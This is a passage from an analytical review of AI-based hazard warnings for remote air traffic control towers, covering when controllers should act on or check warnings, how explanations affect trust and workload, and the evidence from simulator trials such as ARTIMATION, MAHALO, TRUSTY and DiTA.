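
### Act first or check first

A provider can tell controllers to act on every warning and check afterwards, to check every warning before acting, or to choose between the two based on the type of hazard and the time left. The illustrative system shows the drawbacks the first two policies would have over 1,094 warnings.

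| Policy | Hazards acted on | Hazards dismissed | Unnecessary actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act first | 95 | 0 | 999 |
| Check on screen first, clear picture | 85.5 | 9.5 | 50 |
| Check on screen first, in glare | 85.5 | 9.5 | 500 |

The case for acting on a warning before checking the picture gets stronger as the picture becomes less trustworthy. With a clear picture, checking first avoids 949 unnecessary actions but leads the controller to dismiss 9.5 real hazards, so acting first is better if dismissing a hazard is more than 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary action. In glare, checking first avoids only about 500 unnecessary actions, so the threshold falls to about 53 times.

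These ratios understate how bad a collision would have to be, because most dismissed hazards would not end in one. If one in 100 led to a collision, acting first on a clear picture would be worthwhile only if a collision were more than 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary go-around. That is easy to accept for a collision between airliners but less obvious for one with a bird near the runway, which is one reason to treat hazards differently.

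An unnecessary go-around uses extra fuel and time, and the controller has to fit the aircraft back into the traffic. One or two a week might be tolerable at a quiet airfield, but 13 a day at a major airport would not be. A false warning can also create a hazard, as in the Boston near-collision that Cooper reported.

A delayed go-around is more dangerous because it starts lower. On a normal three-degree approach, an aircraft at 140 knots descends almost 4 m every second. An aircraft one mile out when the warning sounds is about 112 m above the runway. With average response times, the pilot starts the go-around at about 86 m. If the controller first spends nine seconds checking with the zoom camera, the go-around starts at about 52 m. The FAA panel listed both a rejected landing at or near the threshold and a serious runway incursion as possible effects of a "Major" hazard.

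*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey) points out that operators who cross-check every warning also lose productivity, although ignoring warnings harms safety. But being able to check warnings can keep people responding to them. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most participants left many warnings unanswered when half or more were false and there was no way to check them. Giving participants a way to check greatly reduced this, though the workload from other tasks affected the result. Controllers may therefore be more likely to ignore warnings at a remote tower without an independent source than at one with radar.

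The best policy is probably to act on some warnings immediately and check others first. If the warning is of an aircraft or vehicle on the runway, the controller could send an arrival around immediately when it is within about two miles, and check first when it is further away. An arrival two miles out at 140 knots gives her 51 seconds, enough for the slow case in the time budget plus a zoom check and a radio call. If the warning is of birds, she could tell the pilot before looking, because the information is useful even if she can't confirm it. Telling a pilot who has not begun take-off to hold position carries little risk, but stopping an aircraft at high speed is riskier and needs better evidence.

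If the controller hasn't yet cleared an arriving aircraft to land, she can also withhold the clearance while she checks the warning. The pilot then expects a possible go-around and, by default, climbs away if the check takes too long.

### When the window is no help

Controllers can miss things through tower windows too. In thick fog they see nothing outside, and on a dark airfield they see mainly lights. CANSO says that small aircraft are hard to detect from both conventional and remote towers. At Haneda, controllers behind windows did not notice an aircraft that had stopped on a dark runway.

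SKYbrary's *Controller Detection of Manoeuvring Area Conflicts* cites an analysis which found that 41% of serious runway incursions could have been prevented if controllers had detected the conflict before clearing another aircraft onto the runway. Remote towers are still rare, so most of these cases must have come from conventional towers, where controllers have windows. In the dark, an infrared camera may be better than a window for checking a warning.

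A window doesn't guarantee a good check, as noted in the reply, but a window and a camera usually fail for different reasons. Darkness affects both, while a dirty lens, a wrong exposure or a frozen frame affects only the camera. In daylight, a controller could rule out most false alarms caused by these camera faults by glancing through the window.

Controllers also rarely lose the view through a window all at once. The FAA panel first voted seven to two that losing the remote picture was a "Minor" hazard. Representatives of the controllers' and technicians' unions then argued that no conventional tower loses its whole view in an instant, and the panel voted again, five to four for "Major". Fog usually gives a controller time to slow traffic before she loses sight of the runway. When a camera fails, she may already have an aircraft on final approach, and the warning software may have lost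 the video too.

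## What explanations add to a warning

An explanation could make a warning quicker to check. If the system shows the controller where a truck is and which rule set off the warning, she can point the zoom camera at the right place and look for the right thing. But an explanation also makes the screen more crowded and takes time to read, and a convincing one could lead her to believe a false alarm.

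### Transparency and the forms of explanation

Many researchers use "transparency" and "explanation" for the same thing. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*. A system is transparent if people can inspect its workings and understand them directly, as they can with a short list of rules. An explanation gives the user a reason for a particular output, usually through an extra method added because the workings are too complicated to follow. Publishing a neural network's structure makes it more open to inspection but doesn't help a controller understand why it marked a bird. A supplier can also give users clear reasons while keeping the software secret.

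The TRUSTY prototype is partly transparent. Its detector is a neural network whose workings people can't read, but the rules that turn a box red are in a readable table. The published design doesn't show the name of the triggered rule beside the box. Adding it would be easy and would show controllers exactly what the software did at that step, whereas explanations of a neural network are usually approximations.

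Suppose that a truck is on the runway and a pilot has reported it by radio. The system could explain its warning in several ways:

| Form | What the controller would see | What she would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured box | A red box around the truck | Whether the object is a truck and is on the runway |
| Highlighted words | "Truck" and "runway" marked in the transcript | Whether the software transcribed the call correctly |
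| Heatmap | Bright colour over the pixels that most influenced the detector | Whether those pixels show a truck or a reflection |
| Counterfactual | "No warning if the truck were 30 m further back" | Whether the system has the truck's position right |

Controllers at TRUSTY's design workshops asked for clear explanations without too much information, according to Ahmed and colleagues. The team therefore chose boxes and highlighted words for controllers, and suggested heatmaps and counterfactuals for developers who need to find out why a model fails. It considered counterfactuals unsuitable for operational use. These choices rest on workshop opinions, which can show what controllers expect to find useful but not how an explanation changes their decisions.

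### A heatmap against a black box

Cartocci and colleagues tested an explanation on controllers in ARTIMATION, an earlier project with the same four partners as TRUSTY. They recruited 21 people at ENAC, the French civil aviation school. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, with an average of 15 years of operational experience, and ten were students about to leave for their first control centre. All of them worked on en-route conflicts.

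A genetic algorithm proposed a solution to each conflict. This kind of program starts with many candidate solutions, scores them, combines and alters mostly the best ones, then repeats. Here, the score depended on how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft had to fly and how many instructions the controller would have to give.

In the black-box condition, participants saw only the winning solution, with the turns in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heatmap also showed the routes the algorithm had explored. Green areas marked safe route changes, which kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart, and red areas marked unsafe ones. A participant could see, for example, that an aircraft could safely turn left but not right, and how long it could delay the turn. This kind of heatmap is more informative than one of influential pixels, because it shows what would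 happen if the controller did something else.

Participants answered questionnaires and wore a headset with eight electrodes that recorded the electrical activity of the brain (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers calculated two indices from it:

workload index = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity at the back

acceptance index = alpha activity at the right front − alpha activity at the left front

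Theta and alpha are brain rhythms of roughly 4 to 8 and 8 to 12 cycles per second. Theta tends to rise at the front of the brain and alpha to fall at the back as mental effort increases. The acceptance index relies on a theory that the left front of the brain is more active when something attracts a person, and that alpha falls where the brain is more active.

| Comparison and measure | F | *p* | η² | Partial η² |
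|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heatmap or black box** | | | | |
| Willingness to use | 4.45 | 0.048 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Expected effect on work | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| EEG workload | 5.22 | 0.034 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EEG acceptance | 3.70 | 0.070 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| **Experts or students** | | | | |
| Willingness to use | 13.21 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Expected effect on work | 16.03 | <0.001 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
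| EEG workload | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EEG acceptance | 3.12 | 0.094 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

η² is the share of all the variation in a measure that the comparison accounts for. Partial η² is that share after leaving out variation that other parts of the analysis account for, such as lasting differences between people. In this experiment, it equals F / (F + 19). The paper labels all its effect sizes as partial η², but those for three of the four measures are ordinary η². The table gives both, calculated from the published F values and sums of squares.

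According to Cartocci and colleagues, the heatmap lowered the workload index and made participants more willing to use the tool. Neither result would remain significant after a common correction for multiple tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125 for four measures.

The questionnaire differences between experts and students would pass. Students were more willing than experts to use the tool and expected it to help their work more, whichever display they saw. The heatmap's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups on any measure, though such a difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 21.

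Lower workload also isn't always an improvement, because it can mean that a controller has stopped checking the advice. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure speed, accuracy or errors, which could have shown whether the heatmap improved decisions. They also say that their results apply mainly to en-route control, and that a busy tower may need simpler cues such as colour-coded warnings.

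### Conflicting accounts of the same experiment

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) almost certainly describes the same experiment as the 2026 paper. The school, the algorithm, the participants' ages and the numbers of men and women all match. The earlier paper's abstract seems to give different participant numbers, with 10 experts and 11 students, but its methods section gives 11 experts and 10 students. The abstract has probably swapped the two numbers.

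The two papers also report opposite results on which display participants preferred. Both combine the same two questionnaire items, on whether participants wanted to use the tool in future and whether they liked its interface. The heatmap scored significantly higher than the black box in the 2026 paper but significantly lower in the 2024 paper (*p* = 0.033). The earlier analysis also included a third display, a storyboard that showed the solution step by step along with alternatives, but this doesn't explain why the order of the other two would reverse. Cartocci and colleagues don't discuss the contradiction.

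The interviews support the earlier result. All 11 experts said they preferred the black box, as did six of the ten students. Three students preferred the heatmap and one the storyboard. Controllers therefore probably did not like the explanation more, whether or not it helped them.

*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) gives first results from nine experts, who rated statements from 1 to 5. Their average confidence when using the tool was higher with the heatmap (3.22) than with the black box (2.89), but their average wish to use it in future was lower with the heatmap (2.33) than with the black box (3.22). These gaps are too small to prove much with nine people, but a controller could reasonably have more confidence in a display that shows alternatives and still not want to use it at work.

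The experts' main objection was that the heatmap took too long to interpret. One said that controllers have one second to understand what a tool proposes. In the experiment, participants had to look at each display for at least 30 seconds, longer than an aircraft at 140 knots takes to fly its last nautical mile. If experts found the heatmap too slow under those conditions, a similar display would be a poor choice for an urgent runway warning.

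They also disliked the red areas, because red on a controller's screen should mean something needs immediate action. TRUSTY's boxes could cause the same problem if an approved runway inspection turns them red.

The experts did see a use for explanations in training, where they would have time to learn how the algorithm behaves. Hurter and colleagues recommend detailed explanations in simulation, then the simplest display at work, with more detail on request. This suits remote towers well. Before her shift, when no aircraft is waiting for her decision, a controller could study why the software mistakes certain shadows for animals.

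### Advice that matches the controller's own style

The European project MAHALO had earlier tested whether controllers accept advice because it resembles what they would have done themselves (Westin, Borst and colleagues, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, 2022). Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, but two had faulty data, so the analysis covers 32.

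Each controller first solved 36 simulated en-route conflicts without help. Four to six weeks later, they came back and received advice from an AI agent on two conflicts they had seen before, presented repeatedly under different conditions. The researchers varied where the advice came from:

- a personal model based on the controller's own earlier solutions
- a group model trained on many controllers' solutions
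- an "optimal" model that ignored controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes

They also varied how much the display explained. At the lowest level, it showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds. The highest level added text that included the distance the advice aimed to keep between the aircraft. Every controller worked with all nine combinations on both conflicts and could accept or change the advice. The Swedish controllers could also reject it.

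The source of the advice affected how controllers responded, but the amount of explanation had no significant effect of its own on any measure, including workload and response time. Westin and colleagues had expected more explanation to improve controllers' responses, but responses were, if anything, worse with more explanation.

However, controllers did not always agree more with advice that was closer to their own solutions. In one Italian scenario, they agreed more with the optimal advice than with advice based on their own solutions. In one Swedish scenario, they agreed much less with the optimal advice than with either of the other two kinds. This may be partly because each personal model relied on only six solutions to a given conflict, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time. The optimal model also behaved differently in the two countries.

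The distance that controllers like to keep between aircraft mattered more consistently. Controllers whose usual margin was close to that of the optimal advice tended to respond to it more favourably. So the study shows that the content of advice affects acceptance more than the explanation does, but it doesn't show that personalised advice is always better.

Personal style matters less for runway warnings than for resolving conflicts between aircraft, where two controllers can reasonably choose to turn different aircraft. Whether a truck is on the runway doesn't depend on the controller, so a system that suppressed warnings because a particular controller usually ignored them would be dangerous.

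### Liking an explanation and relying on it correctly

Suppose that, without an explanation, a controller acts on 80% of true warnings and 20% of false ones. The table applies these rates to the illustrative system's 1,094 warnings, of which 95 are true, and compares the results with those for two hypothetical explanations. A reassuring explanation makes her more willing to act on any warning, so she acts on 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. An informative explanation helps her tell true warnings from false ones, so she acts on 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

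| Display | True warnings acted on | False alarms acted on | All warnings acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76 | 200 | 276 |
| Reassuring explanation | 85.5 | 300 | 385 |
| Informative explanation | 85.5 | 100 | 185 |

A controller might like both explanations equally, so a questionnaire could fail to distinguish between them. Counting the warnings she obeyed would be worse, because it would favour the reassuring explanation. Researchers can find out which explanation helps only by recording her responses to true and false warnings separately.

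An experiment on runway exits suggests that reassuring explanations are a danger. In *A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI*, Pushparaj, Reddy and colleagues (2023) tested an aid that predicted where a landing aircraft would leave the runway and showed the three factors that contributed most to each prediction. Twelve participants completed 67 trials with unusual situations. Although the predictions were often poor, participants who found the aid more transparent trusted it more and became more complacent. They also had a higher mental load.

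This is closer to tower work than the en-route studies, and the increase in mental load is the opposite of what Cartocci and colleagues found. But perceived transparency is a participant's own impression, so the result doesn't prove that the explanations caused the complacency. People already inclined to trust the aid may also have found it easier to understand.

A box has the same weakness. If the software mistakes a smudge on the lens for an animal, it draws a box around the smudge. The box correctly shows which part of the picture set off the warning, but there is no animal. Highlighted words can mislead in a similar way. If the software drops the "un" from "unable to vacate runway", highlighting "runway" doesn't reveal the error.

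Advocates of explanation can reply that its purpose is to help people understand the system well enough to refuse advice that doesn't suit the situation, not to make them accept more advice, so lower acceptance can be a success. Westin and colleagues make this argument, and some of their results support it. With the most detailed explanation, controllers whose preferred margin was far from the optimal model's made larger changes to its advice than controllers whose margin was close to it. In one Italian scenario, the median changes were 2.57 nautical miles and zero. In a Swedish scenario, the figures were 3.24 and 1.05.

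This is the best evidence in these studies that an explanation can help a controller disagree, but some of the significant results may be due to chance. The researchers compared the two groups on seven measures at three levels of explanation in four scenarios, for 84 possible comparisons. Eleven were significant, and about four would be expected to be by chance alone. The controllers were also adjusting safe advice to suit their own preferences, not correcting errors, because the advice aimed to keep the aircraft at least 6.6 nautical miles apart, more than the 5 usually required en route.

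None of these experiments reported how often controllers rejected deliberately wrong advice with and without an explanation. To test this for a remote tower, researchers could mix warnings about real hazards with convincing false alarms, such as those set off by smudges or by trucks waiting just short of the runway, and include an explanation with half of the warnings. If explanations work as advocates hope, controllers will dismiss more of the false alarms when warnings are explained, without dismissing more of the real hazards.

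Until someone runs this test, it makes sense to prefer explanations that controllers can check against a separate source. "Vehicle on runway, no crossing clearance recorded" gives the controller two facts to verify, one with the zoom camera and the other from her flight strips or the radio. A replay of the radio call would let her catch a transcription error that highlighted words would hide. An explanation adds little if she can already see the vehicle on the runway, but it may be more useful when she and the system disagree. Cartocci and colleagues cite research finding that controllers mainly need reasons when the advice conflicts with their own judgement or when they have to document a decision.

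### Explanations that adapt to the controller

Controllers may want more detail when traffic is quiet than when it is busy. TRUSTY proposed adjusting the amount of explanation automatically. Sensors would record brain activity and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. According to CORDIS, software would then estimate the controller's workload, stress, vigilance and acceptance, and the system would change its display and explanations to match. For example, it might show only a red box when estimated workload was high, and add the rule and a close-up from the zoom camera when it was lower.

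The proposal is at an early stage. The project measured stress and mental load to inform the design of adaptive systems, according to Mälardalen University's *D5.2 Report on the methodology of Human factors countermeasures* (2025). But systems that adapt in real time to the controller's trust are still a topic for future research, according to CORDIS.

The MINIMA Consortium's *Concept Description* (2017) already described a plan to use EEG to detect when controllers were becoming disengaged from highly automated traffic, and then to give them tasks that would re-engage them. CODA, a more recent European project, uses estimates of traffic, task load and the controller's state to decide when a digital assistant should take over minor en-route tasks. Its final trials moved the concept only from level 1 to level 2 of the nine-level readiness scale, according to IPTC-UPM, a research centre at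 the Technical University of Madrid.

EEG picks up noise, and fatigue or stress can affect the workload index, as Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge. In their results, differences between participants with the same level of expertise accounted for about 90% of the variation in the index, while the change of display accounted for less than 2%. A single threshold for everyone would therefore mostly separate controllers by their usual brain rhythms. Software could instead compare each controller with her own baseline, but a difference that appears in a group average may still be too small to detect in one person at a given moment.

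The evidence from the acceptance index is even less certain. In the 2024 analysis, experts' scores tended to be higher with the storyboard than with the black box, yet all of them said they preferred the black box. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index captured an instinctive reaction, while the interviews reflected familiarity and practical concerns. The index also may not measure acceptance very well.

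Even perfect measurements of a controller's body would not always show that she needs help, because a controller who has not noticed a truck on the runway may be completely calm. If the system treated her calm as a sign that she had time to read, it could show her the longest explanation when she most needed a short one.

*Air Traffic Controllers' Acceptability of Physiological and Behavioural Data Processing* (Servais, Cressonnier and colleagues, 2023), partly funded by the TRUSTY project, surveyed 174 French controllers, instructors and students. Participants rated how acceptable they found various forms of monitoring, from 0 to 100. The median rating was 65 for a smartwatch that measures heart rate and 60 for remote cameras that track eye movements. Devices that record brain activity averaged about 6.

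The median rating was 100 if only the controller could see her data, 65 if the data went into an anonymous pool for improving tools, and 0 if a manager, colleague or safety centre might see them. Some participants feared that a recording would reveal a medical condition and that they would lose their licence. When asked about their well-being at work, 126 participants expected monitoring to make it worse and only one expected it to improve. But 78% would accept monitoring in a temporary study, so volunteers' willingness to wear a headset in a simulator is weak evidence that controllers would wear one every day.

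A provider could reduce these fears by processing the signals at the desk and deleting them immediately. But after an accident, investigators would need to know what was on the controller's screen. A log of the changing explanations would also show when the system had estimated that she was overloaded, which is the kind of information participants did not want others to see.

A display that removes details when a controller's estimated workload is high could keep switching while she tries to deal with an aircraft. Suppose the system removes details when the estimate goes above 70 on some scale and restores them when it falls below 70. Removing the details lowers her workload to 65, so they come back, but reading them raises it to 75, so they disappear again. Separate thresholds, such as 70 for removing details and 50 for restoring them, would reduce the switching but make the system slower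 to respond.

Controllers also learn where to look. If a line of text usually appears beside a warning, its absence could mean that the system has no explanation to show, that the function has failed or that the controller's estimated workload is high. The controller shouldn't have to work out which while an aircraft is on final approach.

Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) address this problem in CODA in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. They argue that whatever triggers a change must be reliable and stable, because unexpected changes can undermine trust. Their interface shows who is responsible for each task and lets the controller approve or veto what the assistant does. These protections are sensible, but CODA applies them only to non-critical tasks. During an urgent runway warning, asking the controller to approve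 a change of display would take some of the attention the change was meant to save.

There are simpler ways to vary the amount of detail. The controller could open an explanation herself when she has time, as many participants in the ARTIMATION experiment wanted. The system could also base the detail on the time left before landing, if it has a reliable position for the aircraft. It would give a sound and a box for an arrival inside two miles, and add the rule and a close-up for one ten miles out. Controllers could learn this pattern in a simulator, and it would work the same way on every shift without requiring them to wear sensors.

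## What happened when controllers tried AI support in simulated remote towers

The TRUSTY project tested its assistant, APSARA, in the first two weeks of March 2025. Seventeen experienced controllers each managed two airfields in a simulator at ENAC, according to ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025). This is the closest so far to a direct test of AI warnings in a remote tower, but the public summaries give no results.

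### TRUSTY's trial

The controllers directed pushback, taxiing and take-off by radio at Toulouse-Blagnac, a busy international airport. At Muret-Lherm, a small aerodrome in the south of France, they only supervised and could not talk to the pilots. APSARA monitored the video from Muret and the radio frequency that pilots there use to talk to each other (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, 2025).

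The organisers wanted to know how transparency and explanations affect trust. ENAC says controllers worked under "multiple operating mode conditions" but doesn't define them, so the organisers may have compared warnings with and without explanations, or something else. According to Causse and colleagues, the project's simulator studies combined behavioural measures, controllers' own ratings and neurophysiological signals.

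The same review calls the results preliminary but says they underline the relevance of APSARA's "transparent and adaptive feedback mechanisms". The claim about adaptive feedback is hard to accept, because a caption in the review says only that the team intended to deliver it.

In April 2025, ENAC promised to share key insights soon. CORDIS now lists a final report on the project's results and a validation report, which it describes as a qualitative and quantitative assessment with guidelines. It also lists two papers from 2026. Mälardalen University dates one of them, *Challenges and Future Directions for AI-based Systems for Remote Digital Towers*, to May.

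The open data add little. Deep Blue's *Situational Awareness Data* (2026) is a 10 kB spreadsheet, which could hold questionnaire scores but is too small for recordings of gaze or brain activity, and its public record doesn't list the exercise it comes from. Mälardalen University's *D5.4 Report on the methodology of human–machine teaming* (2025) covers how trust forms and what stops people from using AI, but only its abstract is public.

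ENAC says the experiment "was not about measuring controller performance". That is defensible for an early prototype, because volunteers may act differently if they think someone is grading them. But the experiment therefore doesn't show whether controllers noticed hazards at Muret sooner with the software, recognised false alarms, or found hazards the software missed, or whether traffic at Toulouse suffered while they looked at Muret.

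Trust ratings can't fill this gap, because nobody can interpret them properly without knowing whether the software made mistakes. Suppose average trust rises from 4 to 5 on a 7-point scale when the software explains its warnings. If every warning was correct, the rise probably brought trust closer to the level the software's accuracy justified. If half were false, the same rise could be overtrust. ENAC doesn't say whether the software made mistakes, by design or by accident.

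The lack of radio contact also limited what controllers could do. If a truck drove onto the runway at Muret, a controller could look at it and judge the warning, but could not tell the pilot to go around.

Seventeen controllers is a fairly large group for this field. Causse and colleagues point out that developers often test cockpit assistants on very few pilots, sometimes only three. It is still a small group for studying occasional failures. If the experimenters had hidden one hazard from the software and all 17 controllers had found it, the share of controllers who would overlook such a hazard could still be as high as 16%. (For a group this small, the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better than the rough 3/*n*.)

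### The airfield the controller is not watching

In TRUSTY's simulation, the AI monitored the airfield that needed the least attention from the controller. This is the obvious way to use AI in a multiple remote tower, but the system may be the only check on that airfield while the controller is busy with another. Assuming that no warning means no problem is then much riskier than at a single airfield.

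The earlier invented example, a system that misses 2% of stray vehicles in daylight and 30% at dusk, shows how much this matters. Suppose that a controller spots 90% of hazards at an airfield she is watching and none at one she isn't. If the system misses a share *m* of hazards, and a share *a* of them arise while she is watching that airfield, then

share of hazards that nobody catches = *m*(1 − 0.9*a*)

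Without a warning system, *m* is 1. The table gives the number of hazards that nobody catches out of 100 at one airfield.

| Arrangement | Daylight | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| One airfield, no warnings | 10 | 10 |
| One airfield, with warnings | 0.2 | 3 |
| Two airfields, half her attention on each, no warnings | 55 | 55 |
| Two airfields, half her attention on each, with warnings | 1.1 | 16.5 |
| Two airfields, a tenth of her attention on this one, with warnings | 1.8 | 27.3 |

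In daylight, a controller who relies on the system and almost ignores the second airfield does much better than one who watches a single airfield without the system, so her reliance is sensible. At dusk, the same habit leaves almost three times as many hazards undetected as watching a single airfield without warnings. The two arrangements perform equally well when the system misses about 11% of hazards, so a provider that uses AI to justify giving a controller a second airfield needs to know the system's miss rate in all the conditions she will work in.

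The calculation favors the system in one respect, because it assumes that hazards hidden from the software are no harder for the controller to see, although the controller and the software depend on the same cameras.

The laboratory experiments on imperfect aids suggest that controllers might reduce their scanning in this way, but this is uncertain. Validation exercises with multiple remote towers have mainly tested whether the arrangement works at all. In a European exercise in November 2017, one remote tower served three airports. International Airport Review's *Three airport remote tower validation successful* (2018) presents the exercise as proof that this can be safe. Frequentis, which sells such systems, was a partner. By 2023, the European programme considered the concept ready for industrialisation, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*. Neither account describes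 AI warnings.

Research on AI support for air traffic controllers has concentrated on work outside the tower. *Flexible Air Traffic Controller Deployment with Artificial Intelligence Based Decision Support*, a 2024 survey by Meier, Finke and colleagues, found 294 papers from 2020 to 2024 and reviewed 52 of them. Much of the work concerned the upper airspace, and the team found none that directly addressed towers or remote tower centres. They searched Google Scholar with only three phrases and left out papers they couldn't access, so they probably missed some work, such as a 2022 Swedish study of a digital tower assistant.

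Causse and colleagues describe one possible remedy, an eye-tracking assistant for pilots. It compares where a pilot looks with the scanning patterns of 16 experienced airline pilots, and says "check speed" if the pilot has neglected the speed indicator for too long. In a simulator, five professional pilots looked more at the instruments it monitored. But in easy scenarios, it slightly increased their workload and their deviations from the right speed.

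A remote tower could similarly remind a controller that she hasn't looked at the second airfield for several minutes. The reminder would work even when the warning system has missed a hazard, because it depends on where she looks and not on what the software detects. It could also interrupt her during a radio call. In a later cockpit study, Schwerd and Schulte reduced unnecessary reminders by checking whether the neglected instrument showed anything that mattered. The same check would be risky in a tower, because software that missed a hazard at the second airfield could also suppress the reminder to look there.

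### The digital tower assistant

When a controller handling two airfields is busy with one, an aircraft bound for the other may have to wait in a holding pattern, even if there is no other traffic there. A Swedish team designed the digital tower assistant, DiTA, to avoid this by guiding a single simple arrival through its approach. In an earlier paper, *Digital Tower Assistant Functionality and Design*, Lundin Palmerius, Henriksson and colleagues analysed interviews with five experienced Swedish controllers who had tried DiTA in a simulator. DiTA had not yet been automated, so a test supervisor triggered its messages by pressing keys.

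The controllers had camera views of both airfields and a touch screen that showed DiTA's plan. A green area around the planned route marked acceptable deviations. If the aircraft strayed into a yellow area, DiTA would ask the pilot to return to the route. If the aircraft went further, DiTA would try to place it in a holding pattern and notify the controller.

In the first scenario, traffic built up at one airfield for about nine minutes, and then an arrival approached the other. DiTA made a "plong" sound and displayed a prompt for the controller to activate it or handle the pilot herself. All five controllers activated it, but some needed several reminders. In the second scenario, DiTA reported that sensors had detected something on the runway and sent the arrival into a holding pattern. The controllers could take over at any time, but all let DiTA handle the approach up to the final landing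 clearance.

The interviews show fairly clearly that controllers would let DiTA handle routine clearances that follow a known procedure and check that the aircraft keeps to its route. They wanted to stay informed of each step and understand why DiTA made a decision. They did not want it to solve problems creatively. One of the two designers who analysed the interviews concluded that DiTA should be a program that follows fixed rules, "definitely not an AI".

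The controllers had little interest in the many graphs and numbers on the screen, though one followed the whole exchange with the pilot, including the air pressure values. Some said that DiTA's sounds were hard to hear while they were talking to pilots at the other airfield. This complaint and the repeated reminders are probably the most useful results for warnings, because an aircraft one nautical mile from an occupied runway can't wait for a second or third reminder, as an arrival entering the airspace around an airport can.

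DiTA handles this problem sensibly by putting the aircraft in a holding pattern without waiting for the controller. If she doesn't notice the message, the likely result is a delay, whereas an ordinary warning does nothing until she acts on it. The drawback is that false alarms also take effect without a check. DiTA also still needs a detector, because if the software that watches the runway misses a truck, DiTA will follow its fixed rules correctly and let the aircraft continue.

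The study had only five participants, too few to establish how many controllers would accept such a tool. Even if all five people in a random sample accept it, the share among controllers in general could still be as low as about 55%. The paper describes no mistakes by DiTA in either scenario, so we can't tell from the controllers' willingness to leave it alone whether they would have noticed one. The team recorded eye movements but did not analyse them for this paper. They also did not determine how much work it takes to monitor DiTA, or how controllers would cope if it guided several aircraft.

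### Speech recognition

Also before TRUSTY's trial, DLR studied speech recognition in a multiple remote tower for a different task, entering spoken clearances into the traffic system. At the 80.7% recognition rate of the final runs, controllers would have to correct or type in about 19 of every 100 commands by hand.

CORDIS groups this exercise with two others, run by the suppliers Indra in Asker and Leonardo in Rome. According to CORDIS, all three showed that the technology was feasible, and controllers saw potential in it. The work reached level 4 of the nine-level readiness scale.

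Recognised clearances could also help a warning system avoid false alarms about approved vehicles. But if the software fails to record a crossing clearance, the controller gets a false alarm about an approved truck. If it records a clearance she never gave, or assigns one to the wrong vehicle, it may suppress a correct warning. The second error is worse and harder to notice, especially at an airfield she isn't watching. The recognition figures don't separate runway crossings from other commands, so they don't show how often this would happen. A safer design would require the controller to confirm each recognised crossing clearance before the system uses it to silence a warning.

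### Sounds and a vibrating chair

A warning about an airfield the controller isn't watching has to attract attention through a sense other than sight. In *How Neurophysiological Measures Can be Used to Enhance the Evaluation*, Aricò, Reynal and colleagues (2019) tested two kinds of non-visual cue in a simulation of Muret, the aerodrome that TRUSTY later used. Neither cue involved AI. Sixteen professional controllers, with an average of ten years in towers, each worked through two ten-minute scenarios, one with the cues and one without.

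If an aircraft started its engines or moved without permission, the controller heard a repeated tone from the aircraft's direction. For a runway incursion, her chair also vibrated, in a way meant to be uncomfortable. A headset tracked where she was facing, so the tone stopped once she turned toward the event and never started if she was already facing it.

| Measure | Without cues | With cues | *p* |
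|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, runway incursion | 41 ± 35 | 20 ± 30 | 0.03 |
| Response time, unauthorised movement | 58 ± 57 | 10 ± 5 | 0.00006 |
| Workload questionnaire (0–100) | 39 ± 14 | 42 ± 12 | 0.28 |
| EEG workload, whole scenario | 0.004 ± 0.09 | 0.10 ± 0.15 | 0.04 |
| EEG workload, runway incursion | 0.46 ± 0.03 | 0.46 ± 0.06 | 0.79 |
| EEG workload, unauthorised movement | 0.01 ± 0.28 | 0.34 ± 0.54 | 0.04 |
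| Skin conductance | 2.34 ± 0.84 | 2.42 ± 0.82 | 0.049 |
| Performance, rated by an expert (0–100) | 76 ± 5 | 78 ± 6 | 0.29 |

The response times look impressive, but they don't measure the same thing in the two conditions. Without cues, the timer stopped when the controller had dealt with the event, for instance by telling the landing pilot to go around. With cues, it stopped when the controller turned towards the event. Turning one's head is quicker than solving a problem, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit. (The paper prints no unit beside the times. It says the timers recorded milliseconds, but nobody reacts in 41 milliseconds, so these are presumably seconds.)

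For runway incursions, the mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the MITRE simulations of runway warnings, controllers' entire response took 4.6 seconds on average. Adding that to the 20 seconds with cues gives about 25 seconds, still well below 41. But dealing with an unauthorised movement on the ground can involve a longer conversation with the pilot, so the mismatch could matter more for those movements.

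Correcting for multiple tests across nine measures, including the expert's rating of workload, gives a significance threshold of about 0.006. Only the result for response to unauthorised movements would meet this threshold, and the timers are hardest to compare for that result.

Even with a vibrating chair, controllers took an average of 20 seconds to respond to a runway incursion, which is most of the time an aircraft needs to fly its last nautical mile. The spread was larger than the average, which suggests that most controllers responded quickly and a few took very long. The slow responses matter more for safety than the average does.

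Controllers' own workload ratings did not differ significantly with the cues, but the EEG workload index rose. Aricò and colleagues also say that the expert saw more workload with the cues, but the scores in their text show the opposite, 70 with the cues and 79 without. They interpret the extra workload and arousal as helpful engagement, since controllers responded faster and performed no worse. That is plausible over ten minutes, but they acknowledge that it could become fatigue over a longer time, and that the cues might distract controllers used to soundproofed towers.

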